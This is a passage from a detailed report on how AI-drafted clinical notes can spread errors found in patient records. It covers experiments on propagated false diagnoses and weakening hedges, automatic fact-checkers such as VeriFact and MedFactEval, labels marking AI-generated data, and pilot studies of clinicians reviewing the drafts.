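n is the number of patients tested with one type of diagnosis, related or unrelated. For patient i, a is 1 if the summary of the altered record mentions the diagnosis as possible or confirmed, and 0 otherwise. c is the same score for the summary of the control record. If the summaries of 20 out of 100 altered records mentioned the diagnosis, and the control summaries for three of those 20 patients also mentioned it, the rate would be 17%.

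| Model that wrote the summary | Related diagnosis | Unrelated diagnosis | Accuracy rating on the original records (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 31.2% | 23.9% | 2.72 |
| Gemma-4-26B (main test model) | 24.6% | 16.1% | 2.66 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10.2% | 6.0% | 2.35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.7% | 7.3% | 2.28 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 6.2% | 6.5% | 2.48 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.8% | 2.5% | 1.92 |

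For the main test model, the rate was 24.6% for related diagnoses and 16.1% for unrelated ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A second evaluator, GPT-OSS, gave nearly the same rates (23.8% and 15.6%). The summaries almost always kept the hedge, and at most 0.6% stated the diagnosis as confirmed.

The two models with the highest accuracy ratings repeated the false diagnosis most often. The prompt told every model to write only from the notes and to hedge whatever the notes hedged, so a model that repeated "heart failure cannot be excluded" was following its instructions. Nothing in its input showed that no clinician had considered heart failure. Better models may therefore pass on more of the errors in the record.

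How the false diagnosis was written also mattered. When Nemotron wrote the additions, the main test model repeated only 10.2% of the related ones and 8.3% of the unrelated ones. Nemotron typically added five or six words, while Qwen typically added 16. Additions of similar length spread at similar rates.

Standard quality scores did not reveal the problem. Across all the models and measures, only two of 70 comparisons between altered and control records showed a significant difference, fewer than chance would usually produce. A score for a whole summary hardly changes when one clause is wrong or one fact is missing.

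### What a clinician made of the false diagnoses

Gurgenci, the clinician on the team, reviewed 24 pairs of summaries from the main test model without knowing which came from the altered record. He agreed with the automatic evaluator on 22 pairs. The evaluator found all ten cases of propagation that he identified and reported two more.

He judged only 14 of the 24 added diagnoses to be genuine overcalls. Most of the others were reasonable given the record. The software may have missed them there because it searched only for each diagnosis's official title and a list of synonyms. Seven of the 14 overcalls reached the summary, and he rated five of them as likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The researchers had chosen half of the pairs from cases in which the evaluator had found propagation, so seven out of 14 is not an estimate of the propagation rate.

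Liu and colleagues describe the study as preliminary. The artificial notes do not reproduce the mixture in a current hospital's records, and the added diagnoses nearly always used the official wording of billing codes, which clinicians seldom write. The study also left out the strongest commercial models because the data agreement required the researchers to run every model locally. Above all, it tested only one round of drafting. Each inserted summary drew on the original notes alone, and no model read a record that had passed through several rounds.

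### Several rounds

A rough calculation shows how much the design of the tool could matter over several rounds. Suppose each new draft has a 24.6% chance of repeating a false diagnosis that is in its evidence. If each draft is based only on the one before, the chance that the diagnosis survives three drafts in a row is 0.246³, or about 1.5%. If each draft is based on the whole record, the original sentence is there every time, and the chance that at least one of five drafts repeats it is

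$$1-(1-0.246)^5\approx 0.76$$

The true figure is probably lower, because some diagnoses are much more likely to be repeated than others. The calculation also leaves out repeats that clinicians delete before signing. But a diagnosis deleted from a draft stays in the older note, so the next draft can include it again.

Hedges may also weaken over several rounds of paraphrasing. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase sentences from chest X-ray reports, then paraphrase their own output, for up to five rounds. In one example, a report gave chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and the paraphrase attributed the finding to lung disease. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five. The share that became less certain stayed roughly level.

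A language model judged the changes in certainty. It agreed with the human readers' average judgment better than a typical single reader did, though the readers often disagreed with each other. When Belem and colleagues gave the models whole reports, only 2% to 5% of sentences changed in certainty, so the single-sentence figures may overstate the risk for a full note. Belem and colleagues deliberately used simple prompts, while Liu and colleagues told their models to preserve hedges. In a separate test on scientific sentences, adding such an instruction helped, but about 40% of the paraphrases still changed the certainty.

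Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, may not reduce distortion. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mainly tested repeated translation, found that temperature control and tighter prompts limited distortion. But Belem and colleagues found more distortion of certainty when they removed the randomness altogether.

### False advice in real discharge notes

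A Mount Sinai study by Omar, Sorin and colleagues (The Lancet Digital Health, February 2026) tested whether models detect an error already in a note. Two physicians added one false recommendation to each of a set of real discharge notes from the MIMIC database. One recommendation was for patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The researchers also used 140 false health claims from online forums and 300 short invented cases.

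*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary of the study, reports that it tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts, while Mount Sinai's announcement mentions nine leading models and over a million prompts. The basic prompt asked the model to identify medically incorrect or fabricated information. Ten other versions presented the claim with a faulty argument, such as an appeal to popularity.

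*Medical False Statements* (Dennstädt) reports that, with the basic prompt, models accepted the false recommendation in 46.1% of tests on discharge notes and the false claim in 8.9% of tests on forum posts. Acceptance rose when the prompt added that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed the statement, but most of the other faulty arguments lowered it. Overall, GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of false statements, while a small Gemma model accepted more than 60%. Models with over 30 billion parameters usually accepted fewer than 25%.

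Omar and colleagues argue that models tend to accept claims written in formal clinical language. That may be part of the explanation, but the discharge notes and the forum posts contained different claims. One false recommendation in the notes, to avoid citrus before laboratory tests, is harder to recognise as wrong than the forum claim about rectal garlic. The invented cases also had low acceptance rates, although physicians had checked them for clinical realism, so clinical content alone does not make models accept false claims.

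The study measured error detection, not drafting, so 46.1% is not the rate at which a false recommendation would reach the next note. That rate could be higher, because a drafting model is not normally told to look for errors. However, a good summary of past care may have to report what the patient was told, even if the advice was bad. The test was also easier than many real cases in one respect, because a model with enough medical knowledge can recognise bad advice without knowing the patient, but it cannot tell from that knowledge alone that a particular woman does not take warfarin.

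### Copying by clinicians

Errors spread through records long before language models. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary* defines "chart lore" as inaccurate information carried forward for so long that people assume it is true. PSNet's *Sloppy and Paste* describes a case in which a physician had probably pasted "PE" into a patient's past medical history by mistake. Later notes repeatedly listed a history of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, until someone noted that the patient had never had one. The patient was not harmed.

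Half of the words in the Penn Medicine notes were duplicates, and the experiment with false diagnoses does not show that model-written drafts spread errors more than copying does. A clinician's mistaken "possible heart failure" would probably spread in the same way. If clinicians use a drafting tool instead of copying and review the drafts carefully, the number of repeated errors could fall.

Errors are harder to trace in model-written text than in copied text. A copy keeps the original words, so a program such as TRACE can match it to its source and keep only one instance. A model's paraphrase may share no long passage with the source and can look like a second clinician's independent observation. Paraphrasing can also weaken a hedge that copying would preserve.

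To find out which source of error is worse, researchers would have to follow errors through live records. They would need the error rate in signed notes, since clinicians' review removes some mistakes. They would then have to track each unsupported statement through the patient's later notes, recording how often it came back, whether it became more definite and whether it led anyone to order a test or change a treatment. They would need the same data on errors that clinicians introduced themselves for comparison. Hospitals that introduce drafting tools one department at a time could compare departments over the same months.

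Such a study would need to identify which sentences a model had written. The record system at the University of California, San Francisco, could already distinguish typed, imported and copied text character by character, and *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* relied on this for its counts. A similar system would need a fourth category for model-written text and a rule for sentences that a clinician has partly rewritten.

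### Marking text by origin

HL7, the organization behind the main standards for exchanging health data, is drafting a way to mark data that AI has produced or changed. It applies to FHIR, a format that record systems use to exchange items such as test results, diagnoses and documents. The current draft of HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* requires a label, with the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"), on every item that AI has influenced. Developers can also attach a fuller account of the model, the prompt, the patient data it received and the person who reviewed the output. The draft still let developers choose between the label and the fuller account in August 2026, according to Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026).

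One purpose of the standard is to help find affected data later. If a hospital discovered that one version of a prompt had been adding unsupported diagnoses, it could search for everything that version had produced, if someone had recorded the prompt. Two German practices with about ten doctors already use the standard. Their software transcribes speech, removes identifying details, extracts data with a language model and saves the result once a doctor approves it. The software's developer, Malte Sussdorff, is adding an "AI assisted" marker beside each affected field, which a doctor can click to see the details.

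The label is of limited use in stopping the loop, because it shows neither how much of an item AI wrote nor whether a clinician reviewed it. Developers can label individual fields, but a progress note is usually a single block of text, so a false sentence would have the same label as the rest of the note. The draft also gives no guidance on chains of AI steps, such as a September note based on a June note that another model drafted. Sussdorff's team handles this by saving the output of each step separately with its own history.

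Shih (2026) goes further in *Clinical Model Autophagy* and proposes a tamper-evident watermark on every AI-assisted entry and separate stores of notes written without AI. The proposal mainly addresses a different loop, in which developers train new models on text that older models wrote. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) simulated that loop with radiology reports in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. After four generations trained only on the previous generation's output, the vocabulary had shrunk from 12,078 words to about 200, and masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sample. Mixing in real reports reduced the damage. In the loop that Liu and colleagues studied, the model does not change, and the error comes from the notes in its prompt.

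Shih acknowledges that watermarking would be expensive to add to existing record systems and that a mark does not show whether a statement is true. Without marks, hospitals would have to detect model-written text afterwards. In *The detectability paradox*, clinical experts distinguished AI-generated reports from human ones with 60% accuracy, while an automated classifier reached 98%. Notes that clinicians have edited would probably be harder to classify.

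A drafting tool could use the marks to select evidence. If a model-written sentence repeats an older one, the tool could give the next model the older sentence with its original date. It could also leave out a model-written diagnosis that has no earlier source. But excluding all marked text would be a mistake. If the hospital had used a model to draft the June discharge summary for the patient on warfarin, this rule would remove the only note that recorded the end of the treatment.

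## Checking a draft against the record

Even when a sentence is labeled as model-written, someone has to compare it with the patient's record to find out whether it is true. This is slow. When 25 clinicians checked about 13,000 statements from hospital course summaries for a Stanford study, each judgment took almost two and a half minutes on average. At that pace, one clinician would need more than an hour to check a draft with 30 claims. Language models are faster. *Artificial Authority*, a review of language models used as judges in health care, describes one that rated a summary in 22 seconds, while physicians took about ten minutes.

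### Claims, evidence and labels

Most automatic checkers work in three steps. A model splits the draft into atomic claims, a search finds passages in the record relevant to each claim, and a model compares the claim with those passages and labels it, usually as "supported", "contradicted" or "not addressed".

Suppose a draft dated September 25 for the invented warfarin patient includes this sentence, which makes four claims: "The patient takes warfarin, was in hospital in May with a bleed and has no family history of stroke."

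| Claim | Evidence in the record | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| The patient takes warfarin | "On warfarin" (March); "warfarin stopped after a bleed" (June); "on warfarin" (September, copied from March) | Contradicted |
| The patient was in hospital with a bleed | June discharge summary | Supported |
| The hospital stay was in May | June discharge summary, which gives dates in June | Contradicted |
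| The patient has no family history of stroke | Nothing | Not addressed |

A single label for the whole sentence would hide that one part is right. The warfarin claim is the hardest to label. If the search returns only the March and September lines, the checker will label the claim supported. If it also returns the June line, the model still has to recognise that the September line is a copy and not a new prescription.

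The model could have invented the family history claim, or the doctor could have asked about it that morning. The clinician therefore needs to check a claim marked "not addressed", which may still be correct. This problem is common with negative findings. *VERGE* (2026) describes a program that searches notes for symptoms of colorectal cancer. The program does not automatically accept a "no", because a lack of positive evidence does not prove that a finding is absent.

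Splitting can also introduce errors. In one Stanford example, a summary listed several tests that together showed no heart, lung or eye-socket infection. The model turned part of this into "The transthoracic echocardiogram showed no evidence of orbital cellulitis", although an ultrasound of the heart cannot show an infection around the eye. Models also differ in how finely they split. According to a later Stanford paper, *FactEHR*, a test on 2,168 clinical notes, found that one model produced up to 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as another. The percentage of supported claims in a draft therefore depends partly on which model split it.

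### VeriFact

The Stanford system, VeriFact (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), splits both the draft and the patient's record into statements. It stores each statement from the notes, which the researchers call a fact, with the note type, author type, date and time. For each claim in the draft, it searches these facts by meaning and by words, reranks the results and keeps up to 50. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, then reads the claim and the facts, chooses a label and writes a short reason.

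The labels differ slightly from the usual ones. "Not supported" covers claims that the record contradicts or only partly supports, and "not addressed" means that the record does not mention the matter.

In the paper's example, a model summarized the hospital stay of a 77-year-old man with infected bile ducts. VeriFact labelled 27 of the 30 claims as supported, two as not supported and one as not addressed. One of the two unsupported claims was that staff had intubated him because of worsening septic shock, but according to the nursing notes, they had done it for a procedure. The intubation and the shock were both real, so only checking the stated reason could catch the error.

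To test VeriFact, the researchers took 100 patients from MIMIC-III. Each had a hospital course summary written by a clinician, and Llama wrote a second one from the notes. Three clinicians labelled every statement in both summaries, using the patient's other notes, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct. Other physicians decided the cases where all three disagreed. The final dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026), has 13,070 statements, down from 13,290 in the preprint.

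The best version in the preprint agreed with the majority label on 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of atomic claims in the model-written summaries. The version in the journal *NEJM AI* reached 93.2%, according to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026). The number of facts retrieved affected agreement most. Agreement rose as the researchers retrieved more facts, from 5 to 50, and was still rising at 50, the most their hardware allowed. Searching the whole record also worked better than searching only the current stay.

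VeriFact did worse on the clinicians' own summaries. Agreement was about 79% even when the researchers merged the two negative labels. The clinicians had talked to patients and read notes that MIMIC-III lacks, so much of what they wrote had no match in the record. A doctor who edits a draft adds the same kind of knowledge, so checking after editing would probably raise more false alarms than checking before.

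### Agreement when clinicians disagree

Two clinicians gave the same label to 88.5% of the atomic claims from the model-written summaries. Chung and colleagues compare this with VeriFact's best result and suggest that the software checks facts better than the average clinician. However, the 88.5% measures clinicians' agreement with each other, while VeriFact's result measures its agreement with the clinicians' majority label.

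A majority label is easier to match. When three clinicians split two to one, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, but two of the three clinicians match the majority. If p is the agreement between pairs and every disagreement is a two-to-one split, the average clinician's agreement with the majority is

$$\frac{1+p}{2}$$

| Statements from model-written summaries | Agreement between two clinicians | Average clinician and majority (estimate) | VeriFact and majority (preprint) |
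|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic claims | 88.5% | 94% | 88.8% |
| Sentences | 84.7% | 92% | 92.7% |

By this estimate, VeriFact performs about as well as an average clinician on sentences and worse on atomic claims. The estimate slightly overstates the clinicians' performance, because each clinician's own vote helps decide the majority.

Another problem is that most statements in these summaries were true. The preprint's raw and chance-adjusted agreement figures together imply that clinicians chose "supported" about nine times out of ten. As in the test of the detector for Epic's Insights, a checker that flagged nothing would therefore score well, at around 90%. Overall agreement is a poor guide to the share of false statements a checker catches, which is what a hospital needs to know.

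Clinicians agreed least about errors. Among atomic claims that at least one of them had labelled "not supported", agreement between pairs was 34.0%. When three clinicians split two to one, pairwise agreement is 33.3%, so all three rarely chose that label together. Some of these splits reflect different standards, which also changed the error counts for ambient scribes. Others probably occurred because some clinicians missed evidence in the notes. If one clinician finds the line that disproves a claim and two overlook it, the majority label will be wrong, and a checker that finds the line will be marked wrong.

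### MedFactEval

A checker like VeriFact gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong drug counts no more than a wrong date for a routine scan. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) instead checks summaries for facts that clinicians consider important. Senior physicians read the original discharge summaries of 30 Stanford inpatients and listed three key facts for each, such as a new diagnosis or a change in treatment. A language model could suggest facts, which the physicians edited or rejected. A majority vote of ten models then determined whether a new summary contained each fact.

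To test this jury, seven physicians judged the same 90 facts in two sets of summaries. Grolleau and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement two raters would reach by guessing at their usual rates. On summaries by GPT-4o, the jury's kappa with the physicians' majority was 81% (95% interval 66 to 92). The jury found 65% of the key facts in these summaries. If the physicians found about the same share, chance agreement would be 54.5%, and a kappa of 81% would mean the jury and the physicians' majority agreed on about 91% of the facts.

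The researchers also compared each physician with the majority of the other six, a fairer baseline than the one in the VeriFact study, and found an average kappa of 67%. On summaries by DeepSeek-R1, the jury's kappa was 75%, two points above that of single physicians. The interval for that difference ran from 11 points worse to 15 points better, so its lower end fell just outside the 10-point margin that Grolleau and colleagues had set for calling the jury no worse. The jury is probably about as reliable as one physician, but 90 facts are too few to establish much more than that.

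Agreement is lower on some other tasks. *CareTransition-Audit* (2026) compared eleven models with clinicians' labels on 46 questions about each of 50 discharge summaries, and every model had a kappa below 60%.

MedFactEval mainly detects missing facts. The jury also voted on contradictions and found them for 10% to 25% of key facts, depending on the system. One summary described a switch from the blood thinner fondaparinux to apixaban as starting apixaban, which leaves out the earlier treatment. The physicians' panel judged only whether facts were present, so nobody measured how reliable the contradiction votes are. The jury would miss an invented allergy unless it contradicted one of the three facts. Because clinicians have to list facts for each patient, the method suits regular audits and comparisons between tools better than checking every draft. Stanford Health Care separately piloted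 an AI agent for discharge summaries on its wards in 2025, according to Stanford University (2026).

### Choosing which sentences to flag

A score for each sentence is of little use until someone decides which scores should trigger a warning. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, set that threshold with a statistical method called conformal risk control. GPT-5-mini rates each sentence in a summary five times as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0), and the software averages the ratings. It flags every sentence at or below a threshold λ. To choose λ, the researchers use n summaries in which GPT-5, a stronger model, has already marked the unsupported sentences. They take the lowest threshold that satisfies

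$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

R̂ is the share of those summaries in which at least one unsupported sentence goes unflagged, and α is the largest share the hospital will accept. With 350 summaries and α at 15%, at most 51 summaries may contain an unflagged unsupported sentence.

On new hospital course summaries, the software flagged an average of 2.3 sentences per summary (13.5% of sentences) and caught 85.7% of the unsupported ones. It missed at least one unsupported sentence in 12.5% of the summaries, within the 15% limit. Clinicians annotated 46 documents from three of the collections, and the software flagged 88% of the sentences they considered unsupported.

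The limit applies to the average over many similar patients, so it does not bound the risk for one unusual patient. It also depends on GPT-5's labels, so an error that GPT-5 overlooked does not count as a miss. A hospital with different notes would have to set the threshold again using its own examples.

### Revising the draft automatically

A program can also pass the checker's findings back to the writing model. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* with models that wrote discharge instructions from the hospital course summary. After each draft, a detector lists the suspect statements and the model revises only those. The cycle repeats until the detector finds nothing or the program reaches a fixed number of rounds.

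The researchers tried two detectors. MedCat links medical terms in the draft and the source to a standard vocabulary and flags terms that do not match. The other is a prompt that lists hallucination types for a language model to look for. The researchers also trained the drafting model on the original and revised drafts so that it would learn to prefer the revised kind and need no detector later. Clinicians who did not know which method had produced a text counted the errors in drafts by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

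| Method | Unsupported statements | Contradicted facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draft, no revision | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Training on clinicians' own instructions | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Revision without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Revision with MedCat | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Revision with the detector prompt | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Training on revised drafts | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Revision helped only when a detector showed the model what to fix. Training on revised drafts roughly halved the total number of errors but did not reduce contradictions, which may be the more dangerous kind. Training on clinicians' instructions nearly doubled the errors, probably because clinicians include details they know from other sources, and the model learned to add such details without having those sources. The better methods differed by only a few errors, so their order could change in a larger test. On two other small models,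 training on revised drafts cut the number of errors from 26 to 13 and from 15 to 13.

*Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* applies the same idea to SOAP notes from 250 synthetic conversations. Four evaluators check each note's facts, completeness and structure, and look for dangerous inventions. The program then rewrites only the sections with problems. This mattered because a small model that rewrote the whole note sometimes copied the plan into the assessment while fixing something else. The small model's pass rate rose from 26.8% with one draft to 83.2% after up to five rounds, and GPT-4.1's rose from 74.8% to 98.4% after up to three. The program could also send the small model's rejected notes to GPT-4.1, so the larger model wrote only a quarter of the notes.

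As with MedNotes, a pass does not guarantee an accurate note. Only 32.4% of the collection's own reference notes passed, mostly because they left out details that the completeness check required. As the small model revised its notes, their wording moved slightly further from the reference notes. Accepted notes were still closer to the references than rejected ones, so the evaluators detected some differences in quality.

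### Linking each sentence to its source

Software can also link each statement in a draft to the record. *LCDS* (2025) describes a system for discharge summaries that highlights the matching sentences in the record when the clinician clicks on a sentence. GPT-4o chooses these links after a separate step writes the summary, so they show possible support and not necessarily what the writing model used. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes a competition that tests this matching separately, with 147 cases in which programs must link each sentence of an answer to the note sentences that support it.

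MedAgentBrief, the drafting method that Grolleau and colleagues tested alongside their jury, adds links to the source notes as it writes. It drafts a summary from the admission note and the last progress note, then goes through the other notes in order and tags each new statement with the note it came from. Each link leads to a whole note, which the clinician still has to search.

An exact quotation is quicker to check. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models to answer 222 questions from clinical guidelines and to follow each claim with a word-for-word quotation. Software confirmed that the quotation appeared in the source, and a language model judged whether it supported the whole claim. Claude Opus 5 gave a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quoted words fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate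 of full support, at 78.3%.

Nearly all the other quotations from Claude Opus 5 supported part of the claim. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of its claims with full support rose to 85.1%. The sections usually contained the evidence, but the model had quoted too little of it. Guidelines are tidier than patient records, so these figures may not apply to clinical notes. Still, a checker that only confirms that the quoted words exist would have approved almost all of these claims. Zhang and colleagues also warn that readers tend to treat a citation as proof.

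The most direct way to guarantee that every statement in a draft has a source is to copy sentences from the record. *Toward Complete Hospital Discharge Summarization with Abstract Meaning Representation* (Landes, Rao and colleagues, September 2026) describes software that does this for discharge summaries. The software turns each sentence into a graph of its concepts and the relations between them, then matches the graphs of the notes with those of existing discharge summaries to learn which sentences belong in which section. It builds a new summary entirely from sentences in the notes, copied word for word and each linked to the original.

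A clinical informatics fellow and a medical student rated 133 of these summaries from 1 to 5. The summaries scored 5 for correctness, 3.05 for readability, and 1 for both completeness and overall preference. Copying should produce a perfect score for correctness. The other scores were lower because the software discarded most sentences and kept awkward fragments. In one summary from the researchers' own hospital, the patient's history began with a time stamp and the names of the note's editors. Copying also doesn't protect against outdated information, since "on warfarin" would still link to the September note but be false.

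Links to the source data don't necessarily shorten review. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 drafted reports with the data displayed beside the text. They rated the display highly for finding information, but their reviews took as long as before because they still had to verify everything.

### Errors that pass the check

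A checker can work correctly and still approve a false statement if the record is wrong. Chung and colleagues state that VeriFact treats everything in the record as true, and that an error may remain in old notes after a clinician has corrected it in a newer one. A claim-by-claim check would therefore probably have approved the false diagnoses that Liu and colleagues added to hospital records. A checker could warn the clinician when a diagnosis rests on a single sentence or only on model-written text, but it could not determine whether the diagnosis was right.

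Outdated statements also pass, because the record once supported them. The evidence is dated, but in the VeriFact experiments, listing facts by date instead of by relevance made little difference. Chung and colleagues conclude that the judge seemed insensitive to time. For the warfarin patient, ignoring dates would leave two lines in favour of the drug and one against. The benchmark is also a weak test of this problem, since each summary covers one hospital stay, not treatment that changes over months.

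Missing evidence can cause an error in either direction. If the search overlooks the source of a true claim, the checker labels the claim "not addressed" and the clinician wastes time looking for the source. If the search returns the March line but misses the June one, the checker approves a false claim. A false approval is more likely when the checker uses the same search as the writing model, because the search will miss the same passage both times.

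The model that checks a note can also make the same mistake as the model that wrote it. In the VeriFact preprint, the same Llama model wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged the claims. If it read "RA" as rheumatoid arthritis when a nurse meant room air, it could make the same mistake at each step. The final dataset includes verdicts from other judges, including Gemma and Qwen models. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* uses Claude to judge notes by GPT-4.1 and Gemma, and MedFactEval uses ten models to make the decision. But different models are trained on much of the same text, so they may still misread the same abbreviation.

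*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes a program that checks a summary against the record using fixed rules instead of a language model. The program breaks both texts into medical terms with their attributes, values and times, then compares them. Such rules should not repeat a language model's misreadings, but they would probably miss a wrong reason, such as the one given for the metformin increase in the earlier example.

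## Clinician review and legal responsibility

Automatic checks can shorten the list of claims a clinician must verify, but hospitals still depend on that clinician to read the draft, correct it and sign it. Kahl and colleagues, who tested Epic's chart summaries in San Diego, also held the physician responsible for verifying them. In studies of clinician review, doctors who used the drafts at Stanford reported few dangerous errors, while independent raters in the study at NYU Langone Health in New York found that errors remained after review.

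### The Stanford pilot

MedAgentBrief, the Stanford drafting system, builds up a summary note by note and tags each statement with its source. Finally, the model checks the summary for unsupported claims. The output contains a one-line summary, a short narrative and an account of each medical problem. Grolleau and colleagues found that GPT-4o's summaries included 65% of key facts with this procedure, compared with 48% when the model received all the notes in one prompt, but the procedure cost more and took longer.

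The pilot ran from August 1 to October 11, 2025, on a 24-bed Stanford unit at Sequoia Hospital. Its results appeared in JAMA Network Open in May 2026, and Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes how the unit used the tool. Every night, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a new draft for each patient from the physicians' notes, and the doctor in charge received it by secure email in the morning. The 11 hospitalists (doctors who specialize in hospital care) could edit the draft into their discharge summary or ignore it. The system wrote 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges, and the hospitalists used text from the drafts in 219 discharge summaries (57%).

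The hospitalists gave feedback on 100 drafts and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They judged that, without editing, 88 drafts would have been harmless, 11 could have caused mild harm and one was likely to cause moderate harm. Stanford's news article gives 21 for mild harm, which would bring the total to 110. The draft rated for moderate harm described a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but did not mention that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and was taking the oral drug to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers later judged that this draft posed no risk.

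The doctors were free to ignore drafts, and most of the ratings were for drafts they had used. They rated 88 of the 219 used drafts (40%) and 12 of the 165 drafts from which they used no text (7%). A doctor who saw that a draft was poor and wrote the summary from scratch probably left no rating. The error counts also include only errors that the doctors noticed.

Even a random sample of 100 drafts could not rule out rare serious errors. If a share p of all drafts could cause severe harm, the chance of finding none in 100 is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

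$$p=1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 0.03$$

A true rate of up to about 3%, or 11 of the 384 discharges, would therefore be consistent with the result.

April Liang, a hospitalist and one of the researchers, found the drafts most helpful for complex patients with long stays whom she met shortly before discharge. One draft drew attention to a patient's anemia, which was not the reason for the stay but mattered to the family doctor. A reviewer is also least likely to notice a wrong or missing fact in these patients' drafts, because the reviewer did not see most of the stay.

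Among the ten hospitalists who answered surveys before and after the pilot, the average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale of 0 to 4. The study had no comparison group, so other changes on the unit may have contributed. The doctors believed they were saving more than ten minutes per summary, but the savings measured from the record system's logs were much smaller. Of seven doctors with earlier data, five spent less time in the discharge summary and two spent up to 1.5 minutes more. The largest reduction, from 10.7 to 7.8 minutes, was not statistically significant.

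The researchers' explanation is that correcting a draft feels easier than writing from nothing. The logs also recorded time in the discharge summary, so they probably missed the time doctors spent reading the emailed draft and any time they saved on reading old notes. Stanford kept the tool in routine use for six months after the pilot and switched it off in April 2026, shortly before a similar tool arrived from its record vendor.

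### Three minutes to edit

In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) randomly selected 100 general medicine admissions at NYU Langone from December 2023, each lasting four to eight days, so the editors did not choose which drafts to work on. An early Epic tool wrote a hospital course summary for each admission. Because the models of the time had short context windows, GPT-3.5 first summarized the individual notes. GPT-4 then combined these into daily summaries and lists of day-to-day changes, and the final draft drew on those.

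Ten residents edited the model's draft and the clinicians' summary for the same patient, without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to edit each text. Eight attending physicians, the senior doctors who supervise residents, then compared the edited versions. Two judged each pair, also without knowing where the texts came from.

The researchers measured editing with the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into another:

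$$\text{share edited}=\frac{\text{Levenshtein distance}}{\text{length of the longer version}}$$

| Average per summary | Model's draft | Clinicians' summary |
|---|---|---|
| Words before editing | 282 | 226 |
| Words after editing | 237 | 207 |
| Share edited | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Characters changed | 617 | 782 |
| Change in meaning, from embeddings | 2.4% | 4.9% |

The residents changed a smaller share of the text in the model's drafts, but the number of characters they changed did not differ statistically significantly, so part of the gap may come from the drafts' greater length. The measure also doesn't reflect how serious a correction was. Changing "on warfarin" to "off warfarin" takes two characters, or 0.1% of a 2,000-character draft.

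The attending physicians rated the edited model drafts as more complete but less accurate than the clinicians' versions, and they found no clear overall difference in quality. The clinicians' version had fewer hallucinations or other erroneous entries in 52 of the 200 comparisons, though the raters described it as only slightly better in 43 of those. The edited model draft had fewer in 19, and the raters saw no difference in the other 129.

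These ratings apply to the texts after the residents had corrected them, so the extra errors remained after their review. Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that model-written drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now. The attending physicians attributed many of the errors to awkward wording and to events in the wrong order. The chain of summaries, which newer models do not need, could easily have scrambled the order.

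The three-minute limit was severe, and the residents may never have treated the patients whose notes they edited, whereas the clinicians who wrote the original summaries had. The raters often disagreed on how much better one version was, and nobody assessed whether the errors could have harmed a patient. Epic, which makes the tool, employed at least one of the researchers. Even so, the NYU study is better evidence than the Stanford ratings on how well review works, because the raters judged every draft and did not know which texts a model had written.

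### What clinicians change

Hospitals can also compare drafts with the notes that clinicians sign. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this for 62,811 note sections from outpatient visits at University of California Health, where clinicians used ambient scribes from two vendors. A program matched each sentence in the draft with the most similar one in the signed note. Clinicians deleted 216,199 sentences, added 165,939 and reworded 52,542. The first two figures overstate how much clinicians deleted and added, because the program counted a heavily rewritten sentence as one deletion and one addition.

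The study mainly examined hedging terms such as "likely" or "cannot rule out". In the reworded text, their number rose from 6,990 in the drafts to 10,381 in the signed notes. Clinicians added hedging to 4,803 sections where the reworded text had none and removed all of it from 3,135. Of the 6,568 sections where they changed hedging terms, 52% became less certain and 38% more certain. A typical edit would change "the patient has viral infection" to "the patient likely has viral infection".

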